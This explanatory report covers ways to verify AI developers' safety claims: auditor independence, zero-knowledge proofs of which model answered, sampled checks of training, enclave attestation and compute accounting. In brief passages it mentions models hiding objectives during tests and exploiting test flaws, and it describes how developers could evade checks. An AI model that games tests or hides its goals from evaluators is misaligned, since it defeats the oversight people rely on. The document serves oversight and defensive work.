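METR hasn't always presented itself as an overseer. In 2024, it said that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude was a set of informal pilots and that nobody should describe those models as audited. Some of Gyges's criticism applies more to Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors than to METR's research.

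### What happens when companies choose their auditors

Financial auditors have far more formal independence than METR, yet companies have still compromised or deceived them. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron collapsed in 2001.

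An AI evaluator who accepts a company's own benchmark records without rerunning the tests takes a risk similar to the one EY took as auditor of the payments company Wirecard. EY approved Wirecard's accounts for years before the company collapsed in 2020, when it emerged that €1.9 billion supposedly held in bank accounts did not exist. The Financial Times reported that for several years EY had relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee instead of asking a Singapore bank directly about the money.

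These scandals show that auditors can fail, but a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat provides better evidence of how often and why. The state required some polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a different system that the researchers and the regulator tested over two years.

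The researchers randomly assigned 233 of the trial's 473 factories to the new system and left the rest under the old one. Under the new system, they assigned auditors to factories at random and paid each auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers then repeated the pollution measurements at a random sample of the sites. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

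Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles. Repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, so the auditors seem to have chosen numbers that would keep their clients out of trouble.

Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, which suggests that the terms of the work mattered more than the auditors' character. The factories cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations in response, and the worst polluters cut the most.

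### Would the same reforms work for AI?

METR already avoids the most obvious fault of Gujarat's old system, because the companies it reviews don't pay it a fee, but they still choose it and control its access. A central pool would help more with commercial auditors such as Accenture. Developers could pay into the pool in proportion to their revenue or computing power, and it would pay auditors the same amount whatever they found. It could also buy tokens at the market price, which would address Gyges's objection to free tokens.

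Assigning auditors would prevent a developer from picking the most lenient one. Anthropic proposed something similar in June 2026. The Decoder reports that its plan would require developers to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, and would include a system for rating and assigning evaluators to prevent "evaluator shopping". Assignment works less well when there are few auditors. If only five groups can do the work and their staff all know people at the leading companies, assigning them at random won't remove those social ties. Longer waiting periods before evaluators can join a company they have reviewed would help, but would make it harder to recruit evaluators.

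The repeat measurements, or back-checks, could also work well for some safety claims. A second team could rerun a random fifth of an auditor's tests for refusals, or check whether the classifiers were switched on in a sample of products. If an auditor had falsified five results, the second team would have about a 67% chance of rechecking at least one of them (1 − 0.8⁵). The auditor wouldn't know in advance which results the second team would pick.

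Judgements are harder to recheck than measurements. An engineer can measure the smoke from a chimney again, but no instrument can show whether Anthropic's research has doubled in speed. Given the same evidence, one honest team might estimate that research had become 1.4 times as fast, and another that it had become twice as fast. A second team could still establish whether the first had reported the data correctly and considered the main alternatives, provided that it could see what the company had redacted.

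That is one reason to have a public overseer of auditors, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. After the Enron scandal, the United States set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the work of audit firms. In 46% of the audits its staff inspected in 2023, they found that the auditors had lacked sufficient evidence for their opinion. The board concentrates on riskier audits, so the figure for all audits is probably lower, but it shows how much poor work can go unnoticed until someone inspects the auditor's files.

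An overseer for AI could read METR's unredacted evidence and tell the public whether it supports the conclusions. It could also rule on redactions, so a developer would have to convince the overseer that a fact was too dangerous or valuable to publish. It would need legal powers to see the files and its own experts to understand them. Many of those experts would come from the groups it inspected, or from institutes that work with them. METR is a partner of UK AISI and advises the European AI Office, so even these public bodies would need some more independence from METR before they could oversee it.

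The factories in Gujarat also cleaned up because accurate readings could lead to penalties, including closure orders. Independent evaluators would give the public more reliable findings about AI companies if they were assigned their clients, paid from a common pool and strictly overseen. Whether the companies changed their behavior would depend on the consequences of a bad finding.

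## What can cryptography prove about a model that stays secret?

An overseer who reads a company's secret evidence can vouch for it, but everyone else still has to trust the overseer. For a few kinds of safety claim, cryptography can replace that trust with a calculation anyone can check. For example, a developer can prove that a particular model produced a particular answer, without revealing the model's weights.

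### Commitments and hash trees

The simplest tool is a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a short code, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single digit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. A company can therefore publish the hash of a model's weights as a cryptographic commitment, without revealing anything useful about the weights. The company can keep the file secret, but if it swaps the file, anyone who later hashes the new one will see that the result doesn't match the published hash.

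Hashes would remove some of the doubt about which system an evaluator tested. Suppose that before the launch, OpenAI had published the hash of the repaired version of GPT-6.2 Astra, the second of the two versions SecureBio tested. An inspector with access to the company's servers could hash the weights running there and compare the result with the published hash. A mismatch would show that the company had changed the model since the test. It wouldn't show whether the change mattered, because a harmless update changes the hash as thoroughly as removing a safeguard does.

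Short secrets need extra protection. If a company published a hash of its answer to "Has this model crossed our threshold?", anyone could hash "yes" and "no" and see which one matched. The company can prevent this by adding a long random number to the answer before hashing it. It later reveals the number along with the answer so that others can check the hash. Evaluators can use the same method to commit to their questions and pass mark before the developer hands over the model.

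A developer can publish a single hash that covers millions of log entries by arranging their hashes in a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree after its inventor, Ralph Merkle. With four log files, A, B, C and D, the developer first hashes each file. It then combines the hashes of A and B and hashes the result to get AB, and does the same with C and D to get CD. Finally, it hashes AB and CD together to get the root, the only hash it publishes.

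To prove later that C was one of the four files, the company gives an auditor C, the hash of D and the code AB. The auditor hashes C, combines that hash with the hash of D, combines the result with AB, and checks that the final code matches the published root. The other three files stay secret. Doubling the number of files adds only one code to the proof, so for a million files the auditor needs about 20 codes.

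Hash trees can reveal that a company changed its records later, but they can't show that the records were accurate to begin with. Suppose a log from March records that a company's classifiers were off for nine hours. If the company published that day's root, it can't quietly delete the entry in June, because the altered log would produce a different root. But it could have left the lapse out in March, and the published root would then match the incomplete log.

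### How a company proves which model answered

Customers can't hash a model that sits on someone else's servers, so they can't tell whether an answer came from the model they paid for. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) describes a dishonest provider's incentive to swap in a weaker model that is cheaper to run. Evaluators similarly can't confirm that the public gets the model they tested.

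A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Ilango's *Gödel in Cryptography* gives the example of proving that a Sudoku puzzle has a solution without revealing the solution. *JSTprove* (2025) lists three properties such a proof needs. An honest prover can always convince the checker of a true statement (completeness), a dishonest prover has only a negligible chance of convincing the checker of a false one (soundness), and the checker learns nothing about the secret inputs (zero knowledge). For an AI model, the secret inputs are the weights.

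In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a system of this kind that it built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes the aim as letting a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from that model. The method has four steps.

The provider first commits to the weights. It needs a more structured commitment than an ordinary file hash because it will later have to prove facts about individual numbers in the file. FlashProve takes about 39 minutes to compute this commitment for a large model. One commitment then covers about 16 million requests, according to *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026).

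Next, the provider turns the model's arithmetic into equations. A language model computes its answer with a huge number of multiplications and additions, along with a few more complicated functions. Proof systems generally work with whole numbers, so the provider scales up the weights and inputs and rounds them. With a scale of 1,000, a weight of 0.731 becomes 731 and an input of 0.250 becomes 250. Their product must be 182,750, and if the provider records any other number, the equation fails. Each step gives an equation like this, and if all of them hold, the provider computed the answer correctly.

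The third step is to prove that they hold, without the checker having to redo the work. The trick is to test random combinations of the equations. Suppose a provider says that two tables of numbers, A and B, each with 4,096 rows and columns, multiply to give a third table, C. Multiplying them again in the ordinary way would take about 69 billion multiplications. The checker can instead pick a random column of numbers, r, and test whether

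A × (B × r) = C × r

This takes about 50 million multiplications. If even one entry in C is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ, because the provider couldn't have known r when it wrote C down. Modern systems use the sumcheck protocol, a more powerful relative of this test that doesn't require the checker to have the tables. 杨 (2026) reports in *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统* that FlashProve runs about 2,000 sumchecks for each inference.

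The provider also has to show that each layer's output is the next layer's input. *NanoZK* (2026), another proof system, has the provider hash the numbers passing between layers. The proof for layer 12, for example, has to start from the numbers that layer 11 produced, so a dishonest provider can't combine parts of two different computations.

Finally, the customer runs a program that checks the proof against the published commitment. With FlashProve, the check takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor and doesn't require access to the weights.

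### Why attention is expensive

Multiplying by large tables of weights accounts for most of a model's ordinary computing, but for only a small part of the time needed to produce a proof. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) estimated proving times for four models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, reading 512 tokens at a time. The totals ranged from 41 to 59 seconds, of which the main multiplications by weights took about 4 to 6 seconds. A single function, softmax, took 56% to 64% of the total.

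Softmax is part of attention, the mechanism that sets how much each token influences the others. The model computes a score for every pair of tokens, and softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to one. That takes exponentials and division, which are hard to express as additions and multiplications of whole numbers. The provider instead uses a public table of inputs and their correct outputs, and proves that every input-output pair it used appears in the table.

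There are a lot of pairs to look up because 512 tokens produce 512 × 512 = 262,144 scores, and the model calculates a separate set in each of its attention heads, which run in parallel. OPT-1.3B, one of the four models, has 32 heads, so it needs about 8.4 million scores in every layer. Doubling the length of the text quadruples that number. Making the model bigger is less of a problem. Across the 14 models that Liang and colleagues considered, a 104-fold increase in parameters raised the estimated proving time only about eightfold.

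Keeping a model secret adds little work to a proof. Dalal reports in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that VEIL, a tool from the proof company Succinct, adds the zero-knowledge property to a hash-based proof with about 3% more work. Nearly all of the work goes into proving that the computation was correct.

### What proofs cost now

The time needed to prove an inference has fallen very quickly. According to *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang), an early system called ZKML needed about an hour for a version of GPT-2 with 81 million parameters. A separate system, zkLLM, published in 2024, could handle 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for zkLLM on a smaller model. Gailly,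 Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *DeepProve*, then proved whole answers, not just single steps or components.

| System | Model | Proving | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds per inference | 2.4 seconds |
| DeepProve (2026) | GPT-2 | 174 tokens a minute | 1 to 3.7 seconds |
| DeepProve (2026) | Gemma 3 | 86 tokens a minute | 1 to 3.7 seconds |
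| zkLLMPoT (2026) | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds for 512 tokens (estimate) | Under half a second |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | About 110 tokens a second | 17 seconds per 1,024 tokens |

The systems ran on different hardware and prove slightly different things, so the table gives only a rough comparison. The zkLLMPoT figure is the least certain, because Liang and colleagues timed the main operations separately on artificial numbers and added up the times.

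FlashProve's model is a mixture of experts that uses only about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, and the computation needed for a proof depends on the smaller number. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that the only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. FlashProve takes about nine seconds on one Nvidia H100 chip, more than 5,000 times as fast.

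FlashProve reaches 110 tokens a second only by proving 24 requests at once, which takes nearly four minutes. It proves a single request at about 17 tokens a second, so the proof of a 1,024-token exchange arrives a minute after the answer. Each proof is nearly 19 megabytes, thousands of times the size of the text it covers.

According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, generating a proof takes 72 to 94 times as much chip time as producing the answer. A provider that needs 10,000 chips to serve its customers would need at least 720,000 more to prove every answer.

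The provider doesn't have to prove every answer, though. FlashProve makes its proofs after the model has answered, so customers or a regulator could pick one request in 1,000 at random and ask for a proof of that one. This would add about 7% to 9% to the provider's chip time. The provider wouldn't know in advance which answers it would have to prove, and it couldn't produce a valid proof for an answer that came from a different model.

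An offer like this is a good costly signal because an honest provider pays only for the computing, while a provider that swaps models would expose itself. Spot checks can bring p, the chance of detection, close to one for this one kind of breach. A customer who catches a swap still needs a contract or a law to penalize the provider.

Some methods take less computation but give weaker guarantees. In the design by Anchuri and colleagues, the provider uses a hash tree to commit to all the intermediate numbers in the model's computation, then reveals those along a few paths through the network. Checking takes about 12 milliseconds. But the provider has to reveal some of its weights each time, and the security depends partly on an assumption about how differently two models behave internally. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) takes compact fingerprints of a model's internal activity,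 which a checker who has the weights can recompute. That could suit an auditor with white-box access, but it doesn't help the public. A third approach is to trust a sealed processor to report which model it is running, which takes much less computation than a proof.

FlashProve is a research prototype, which Anthropic calls "intermediate progress, and not a completed research agenda". It handles at most 1,024 tokens per request, roughly 750 words of question and answer combined, which is too few for most serious work. The start-up Attestable, which announced its own proof system in August 2026, allows about 16,000 tokens, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes real-time proofs for frontier models as increasingly plausible in the coming years.

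### Tying a test score to a model

Proofs already take little enough computation to be practical for some safety tests, because a test involves far fewer requests than a public product. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers publish benchmark scores with a proof that a fixed, secret set of weights produced them, so that readers don't have to take the scores on trust.

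A developer that sees an audit's questions first can train the model on them and then commit to the resulting weights. Liang and colleagues therefore have the auditor decide what to measure, the developer commit to the weights, and the auditor then choose the questions. The auditor could measure how well the model predicts a set of texts, how differently it treats two groups of people, or how it responds to requests it should refuse. Since the developer eventually sees the questions, the auditor has to write new ones for the next model.

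At FlashProve's speed, one chip could prove the answers to 3,000 short prompts in less than eight hours. The auditor would need about 14 hours to check the proofs on an ordinary processor and 56 gigabytes to store them. The proofs would tie every answer to one set of weights, and members of the public could ask for proofs against the same commitment. Such proofs would be much stronger evidence than a comparison of the answers' statistical signatures, the method that AAL-2 auditors have now.

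Proofs are less practical for long tasks. UK AISI allowed models up to 100 million tokens in its hacking exercises, and an agent doing such work needs far more than 1,024 tokens of context. The short question-and-answer tests for which proofs are most practical provide the least evidence of how a model behaves as an agent.

The proven computation may also differ slightly from the one customers get. Most systems prove what a rounded copy of the model does, whereas the original runs on chips that use decimal fractions and round them in their own way. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this difference acceptable for inference. For a refusal test, the auditor should still check that the rounded copy and the original refuse the same requests.

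### Can a developer prove how it trained a model?

Many safety claims are about training. A company may say it removed papers on dangerous viruses from the training data, or that a training run used less computation than a legal threshold. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations to identify the most powerful general-purpose models, and relies on developers to report their own totals.

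*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Suppakit Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, 2024) presents a complete method for auditing small models while their data and weights stay secret. The developer commits to its data and weights, and proves that training on the data produced the weights. An auditor can then ask, for example, whether the data includes a certain copyrighted work, and get a proven answer without seeing the data.

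This is far too slow for large models, because the developer has to prove every step of training. Liang and colleagues list a time of 328 seconds per step for that system, on an image model with 3.5 million parameters. Another system, Kaizen, takes 882 seconds per step with 10 million parameters. At that rate, a million steps would take 28 years, for a model tens of thousands of times smaller than the largest ones. Proving that a finished model performs as claimed takes much less computation, since the amount doesn't grow with the length of training, but it doesn't show how the developer trained the model.

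The alternative is to check a random sample of the training. Researchers call this proof-of-learning when the aim is to show that someone did the training, and proof of training data when the aim is to show which data it used. The developer commits in advance to the data, the starting weights and the training procedure. At regular intervals, it saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, and publishes the copy's hash. Once all the hashes are public, the auditor picks random segments, each running from one checkpoint to the next, and repeats the training from the first checkpoint using the committed data. If the developer told the truth, the auditor ends up with the second checkpoint.

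The arithmetic is the same as for a model with a clean test record. If a fraction f of the segments is false and the auditor checks k of them at random, the chance of catching at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If 1% of the segments are false, checking 300 at random will find at least one false segment with a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If 10% are false, 29 checks give about the same probability. The number of checks needed depends on the share of false segments and hardly at all on the length of the run, so sampling works for very large models. The formula also applies to spot checks of a provider's answers.

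If a training run is divided into 10,000 segments, an auditor who checks 300 of them repeats 3% of the training. For a run that cost $100 million, that would take about $3 million of computing. Shorter segments reduce the computing needed for each check, but the developer then has to store more checkpoints. One copy of a 405-billion-parameter model's weights takes up about 810 gigabytes, so 10,000 copies would take up 8.1 million gigabytes.

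Sampling is good at catching widespread falsification but bad at catching a single false segment. If only one of the 10,000 segments is false, the auditor has to check 9,500 of them for a 95% chance of finding it. A developer that trained for months on undeclared data would almost certainly be caught, but someone who added a few harmful documents to one segment would probably escape detection.

Repeating a segment exactly is also hard, because chips that work in parallel may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding slightly. If the auditor allows for small differences, a developer can hide cheating within them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would require the developer to use settings that always give identical results. In tests on a model with 7 billion parameters, such settings slowed training by 1.6% to 8.2%.

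An auditor who repeats a segment sees the weights and the data, which a developer may refuse to allow. To keep both secret, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that the developer repeat the segment instead, then prove in zero knowledge that the numbers match the hashes it published during training and that a random sample of the calculations is correct. They estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of a $100 million run. By an earlier estimate, proving training with existing methods would cost about 500,000 times as much as the training itself.

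Their design is still a proposal. In June 2026 they thought a working prototype was about three years away, and they list 13 problems that researchers have to solve first. The design covers only the first stage of training, and only for models that use all their parameters on every token. Mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning would come later, so the design couldn't yet be used to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's statements that they had slowed reinforcement learning.

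Another difficulty is that the developer produces all the hashes, so it could invent a consistent set of records for a training run that never took place on the declared machines. No amount of sampling would rule this out. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that the auditor attach a device to the network cables between the developer's computers to record hashes of the data passing through. This would provide independent evidence for the proof, but someone would have to visit the data centre, so a purely mathematical method isn't enough to verify training claims.

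### What the proofs depend on

The security of all these methods depends on some mathematical problem being too hard for a cheat to solve. FlashProve depends on the hash function BLAKE2. To break the commitment, a dishonest provider would have to find two different inputs with the same hash. For a 256-bit hash, the best general method needs about 2¹²⁸ attempts, far more than all the computers in the world could make.

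zkLLMPoT relies on the discrete logarithm problem on elliptic curves. Multiplying a point on such a curve by a secret number is easy, but working out the number from the result is extremely hard for ordinary computers. A large enough quantum computer could do it. Succinct's *How Close Can Proving Get to Computing?* carries a notice of a paper by Google Quantum AI, which it summarises as bringing the quantum threat to blockchains decades closer than expected. Blockchains mostly use elliptic curves too, so the same advance would threaten proof systems like zkLLMPoT. It doesn't threaten FlashProve in the same way, because no known quantum method breaks a good hash function so completely.

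A proof that someone checked in 2026 will still be good evidence if quantum computers arrive in 2035. But if a developer used elliptic curves to commit to a model in 2026 and has to prove something about it in 2035, the developer might by then be able to pass off different weights as the original. Commitments that regulators may need years later should therefore use hashes.

Progress on hard problems in general wouldn't necessarily affect these proofs. A new algorithm can be faster in theory but useless against a particular hash function at the size people use. The proofs also don't have to be perfect. Ilango notes a classical result that zero-knowledge proofs must give up perfect soundness, so there is always some tiny chance that a proof of a false claim will pass. Liang and colleagues calculate about 127 bits of security for their system, which makes that chance far smaller than the chance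 of a hardware fault.

Faulty software is a more realistic danger. Claude did much of the work on FlashProve, and people can't easily review that much cryptographic code by hand, so Anthropic had the main security properties proved in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. The team also wrote a slow reference checker in Lean and a fast one for daily use, and the two agreed on every test proof. Pogorelec reports that the team still doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system. The program that produces the proofs hasn't been verified this way. A bug there shouldn't make a sound checker accept a false proof, but it could leak information about the weights.

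### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof can show that a particular model earned a test score, but it can't show that the test measures safety. If a model hides an objective during a test, the proof will correctly confirm that this model gave the reassuring answers. Seth and Sankarapu's objection to behavioural tests therefore still applies.

A valid proof about the weights also doesn't cover the other parts of the system, such as safety classifiers. If FlashProve had covered the 133 million contractor chats that Anthropic ran without its biological-weapons classifiers, every proof could have been valid, because the right model was answering. Many classifiers are models too, so a developer could also commit to them and prove that they had screened each request. That would take more computation, and the auditor would have to know which classifiers were supposed to run.

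The largest gap is undeclared models. A developer can commit to one model, prove that every answer came from it, and run a more dangerous one in another building. Razzaq lists a use for FlashProve that might help. A regulator who knew that certain chips were busy answering customers' questions would know that they weren't training a new model at the same time. But the regulator would first need a reliable count of the developer's chips and some way of telling which chip had done which work.

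## Can hardware show which model was trained, tested and deployed?

Evidence from hardware can help inspectors look for undeclared models and can show which software a declared machine is running. But to rely on this evidence, outsiders have to trust the chipmaker.

### How a chip attests to its software

A trusted execution environment, often called an enclave, works like a small sealed computer inside a larger one. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and keeps the machine's main operating system out. The data centre's operators can still switch the enclave off.

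A distant user can't see whether an enclave is really running or what software it contains. Remote attestation provides evidence of both:

1. When the enclave starts, the processor hashes the firmware and software it loads. These hashes are called measurements.
2. The enclave creates a pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message to the enclave, but only the enclave has the private key that decrypts it.
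3. The processor signs the measurements and the public key, using a secret signing key that the hardware maker vouches for.
4. The user checks the signature, then compares the measurements with the published values for approved software.
5. If they match, the user encrypts some data with the enclave's public key and sends it.

If an operator altered the software to save a copy of the data, the measurements would change, so the user would send nothing. But a matching measurement only shows that the enclave loaded the approved software, and someone still has to read that software and decide whether to approve it.

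### Testing a secret model with secret questions

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit for parties that don't trust each other. The developer won't show the auditor its weights, and the auditor won't show the developer its questions. Neither trusts the operator of the machines, but both trust the maker of the secure hardware. In the prototype, Amazon's cloud business both made the secure hardware and operated the machines, so the parties had to trust the operator too.

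The auditor and a regulator first agree on the test code and questions. The developer and the auditor then each check the enclave's attestation and send their encrypted files to the enclave. The enclave runs the test and releases one overall result, with a signed statement that ties it to the hashes of the model and the test. The statement goes into a public log.

The developer can later serve customers from another enclave, which checks the model's hash against the log and stops if they don't match. With each answer, the customer gets a signed statement linking the prompt, the answer, the model and its audit result. Customers of GPT-6.2 Astra could have used such statements to check that they were getting the repaired version that SecureBio tested.

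Releasing only an overall result protects the questions but also prevents anyone from reviewing individual answers. METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 fell by about half once reviewers excluded successes that exploited flaws in the tests. If a sealed audit had released only the first estimate, nobody could have made that correction.

Schnabl and colleagues tested their design on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, using 500 prompts for each of three benchmarks. To fit the model into the enclave, they had to round its weights to four bits. The rounded model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge exam, compared with 58.9% for a more precise copy on a graphics chip. It gave toxic answers to 2.4% of prompts, compared with 2.6% for the more precise copy, and was somewhat worse at summarising text.

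Running the model in the enclave cost 2.2 times as much per token as running it on the same kind of ordinary processor without one, which in turn cost 21.7 times as much as using the graphics chip. The sealed test therefore cost about 48 times as much as a normal test on a graphics chip, although the paper's introduction and conclusion give the figure as 21.7. At the prototype's prices and speed, 3,000 answers of 200 tokens each would still cost only about $35, but they would take nearly four days instead of 50 minutes.

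Graphics chips with their own sealed mode remove most of this delay, and Schnabl and colleagues expected them to cut the overhead to as little as five times. Google DeepMind's pilot in August 2026 used such chips to test a much more capable model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes the procedure. Each side uploads its code and private files, then both sides review and approve the code, parts of which may be redacted. According to OpenMined, whose software ran the pilot, both the questions and the model's responses were hidden from Google. Google therefore couldn't study and fix a failure unless the evaluators chose to describe it.

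### Apple's public record of its software

Apple already uses attestation in a consumer product. When an AI request is too demanding for an iPhone, the phone sends it to Apple's servers, and Apple promises not to keep or look at the data. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains how the phone checks the server before sending the request.

Apple publishes the measurements of all the software on these servers in a log designed so that nobody can remove an entry undetected. The phone encrypts each request so that only servers whose attested measurements match a release in the log can read it. If Apple's staff put altered software on a server, phones would send that server nothing unless Apple listed the software publicly. Apple also promises to publish the software itself within 90 days of listing it, and pays researchers who find important flaws.

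This privacy promise is closer to binding than most AI safety promises because it would be hard for Apple to break it secretly. But Apple also writes the phone's software, so it could change the check.

An AI developer could use the same method for safety claims. The approved software could include the classifiers that block help with biological weapons, and customers' computers could refuse to connect to any server that wasn't running them. With such a system, Anthropic would almost certainly have noticed that it was running 133 million contractor chats without those classifiers.

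In June 2026, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, which use chips from Nvidia and Intel. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that the most sensitive components need attestations that depend on at least two independent suppliers, and that Apple records all the hardware in a tamper-evident ledger. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) says that Google and Apple made the software underneath the enclaves open source so that outsiders could inspect it. Apple was still phasing in the full protections over the summer.

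*Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff*, from flyingpenguin, argues that outsiders can't confirm that Apple's published source code matches the program running on its servers, because they can't compile the code and get exactly that program. Apple does publish the compiled programs that run on the servers, so researchers can examine them, but this is much slower than reading source code.

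The same post cites an audit of a similar system at WhatsApp, in which the security firm Trail of Bits found eight serious flaws that made it possible to pass attestation with an incomplete measurement. If a server loads its filter settings after the chip has taken its measurements, someone could also switch off a safety classifier without changing the attestation.

### Rechecking training inside an enclave

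Large models don't fit in most enclaves, and training takes even more memory than answering questions. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that training a small image model entirely inside an enclave took 31 times as long as usual. Their system, AFTUNE, therefore trains on ordinary chips and uses an enclave only to check the work afterwards.

AFTUNE is designed for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model (adapt it with further training). The system divides the work into blocks, each covering a few of the model's layers for a few training steps. The company saves the numbers that enter and leave each block and sends their hashes to the customer. After training, the customer picks some blocks at random, and an enclave on the company's premises repeats them. The customer learns whether the results match but does not see the weights.

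On a model with 14 billion parameters, this record-keeping made training 11% to 28% slower, depending on the size of the blocks. The enclave took 30 seconds to two minutes to check each block. Storage is a bigger burden, because 2,048 training examples produced at least 179 gigabytes of records. At that rate, 100,000 examples would produce about 8,700 gigabytes.

The chance of catching a dishonest provider depends on how much of the training it has to falsify. Jin and colleagues calculated the odds for a model with 8 billion parameters:

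| What the provider does | What the customer checks | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skips a quarter of the training steps | 5% of all blocks | 87% |
| Replaces 10% of the training data | 20% of all blocks | 36% |
| Replaces 10% of the training data | 10% of the blocks where data enters | 98% |
| Alters 10% of the weights in one step | 50% of all blocks | 50% |

A customer who knows what kind of cheating to look for can therefore check far fewer blocks.

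AFTUNE can also check a model's answers, but rounding makes this harder in bfloat16, a common low-precision number format. Harmless differences between machines were often about as large as the changes a cheat would need to make to alter an answer. Jin and colleagues recommend checking answers in a more precise format, which takes more memory.

Applying the method to a frontier developer would be harder. AFTUNE's customers supply the training data, so they know what it should be, but an auditor would first have to find out what data the developer used. Nobody has shown that the method works on the largest models, either.

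### Could a developer hide a training run?

Checking a declared training run can't reveal an undeclared one. To find undeclared runs, inspectors need compute accounting, which AAL-3 auditors would also use to look for chip time that the records don't explain. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how governments could use it to check each other's data centres. Scher and Thiergart both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI.

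The records have to be very complete. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 3.6 × 10¹⁸ an hour, so a training run at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations would take at least 2.8 million chip-hours. A company with 10,000 of these chips has 87.6 million chip-hours a year, and the run would use about 3% of them. With 100,000 chips, the share falls to 0.3%, and a small gap in the records could conceal the whole run. Real training doesn't reach a chip's top speed, so a hidden run would use somewhat more chip-hours than this.

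Even honest records may not match the amount of computing that chips performed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a developer that declares a run of 10²⁵ operations when its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. The extra work could be innocent, because developers often recalculate some numbers to save memory, or it could be a hidden second run half the size of the first. Inspectors could repeat a sample of the declared work to measure how much computing it needs.

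Counting chips requires the least new technology. Inspectors could visit data centres, check the hardware and install cameras almost immediately, if the owners let them in. Tracking new chips is also feasible because only a few companies make them.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes gathering other evidence with sensors that measure how much power the chips draw and devices that record a random sample of the data passing between chips. If the chips use more power than the declared work needs, or take suspiciously long to finish it, they may also be doing something else. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a related design that would capture the traffic entering and leaving a group of computers so that it can be checked later. The design isn't meant to find computers that the owner hasn't declared.

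Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone would catch someone determined to cheat. They see more promise in limiting the connections between chips. Chips training a large model together must exchange huge amounts of data, far more than they need to answer questions in text. A data centre could connect 128 chips to each other at high speed but give the group only a slow link to other chips. The group could still serve customers but would be very inefficient for a large training run. This would constrain the developer directly, though new methods of training over slow connections could weaken the limit.

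*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes having chips keep evidence of training. At random moments, a chip's built-in software would save the part of the model's weights held in the chip's memory and record a hash of it. The developer would keep a full account of each training run and show that this account explains the saved weights. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, checking their serial numbers and records and looking for signs of tampering.

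The number of inspections depends mainly on how many chips the forbidden run uses. In one of Shavit's examples, a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations occupies about 4,030 H100s for a year. If the developer owns 100,000, a randomly chosen chip has a 4% chance of having taken part. Shavit assumes one snapshot every ten days on average, so about 95% of the participating chips would have saved at least one in the past month. Each inspection then has about a 3.8% chance of finding evidence, and the chance that 60 inspections a year find some is

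1 − (1 − 0.038)⁶⁰ ≈ 90%

These figures count only the computing beyond the permitted limit, because earlier snapshots wouldn't prove a violation. For a run the size of GPT-3, which needs only ten chips for a year, the same developer would face 24,300 inspections. Random inspection is therefore practical for the largest runs but not for small ones. As training methods improve, developers will need less computing to reach a given level of ability, so dangerous runs may become harder to find.

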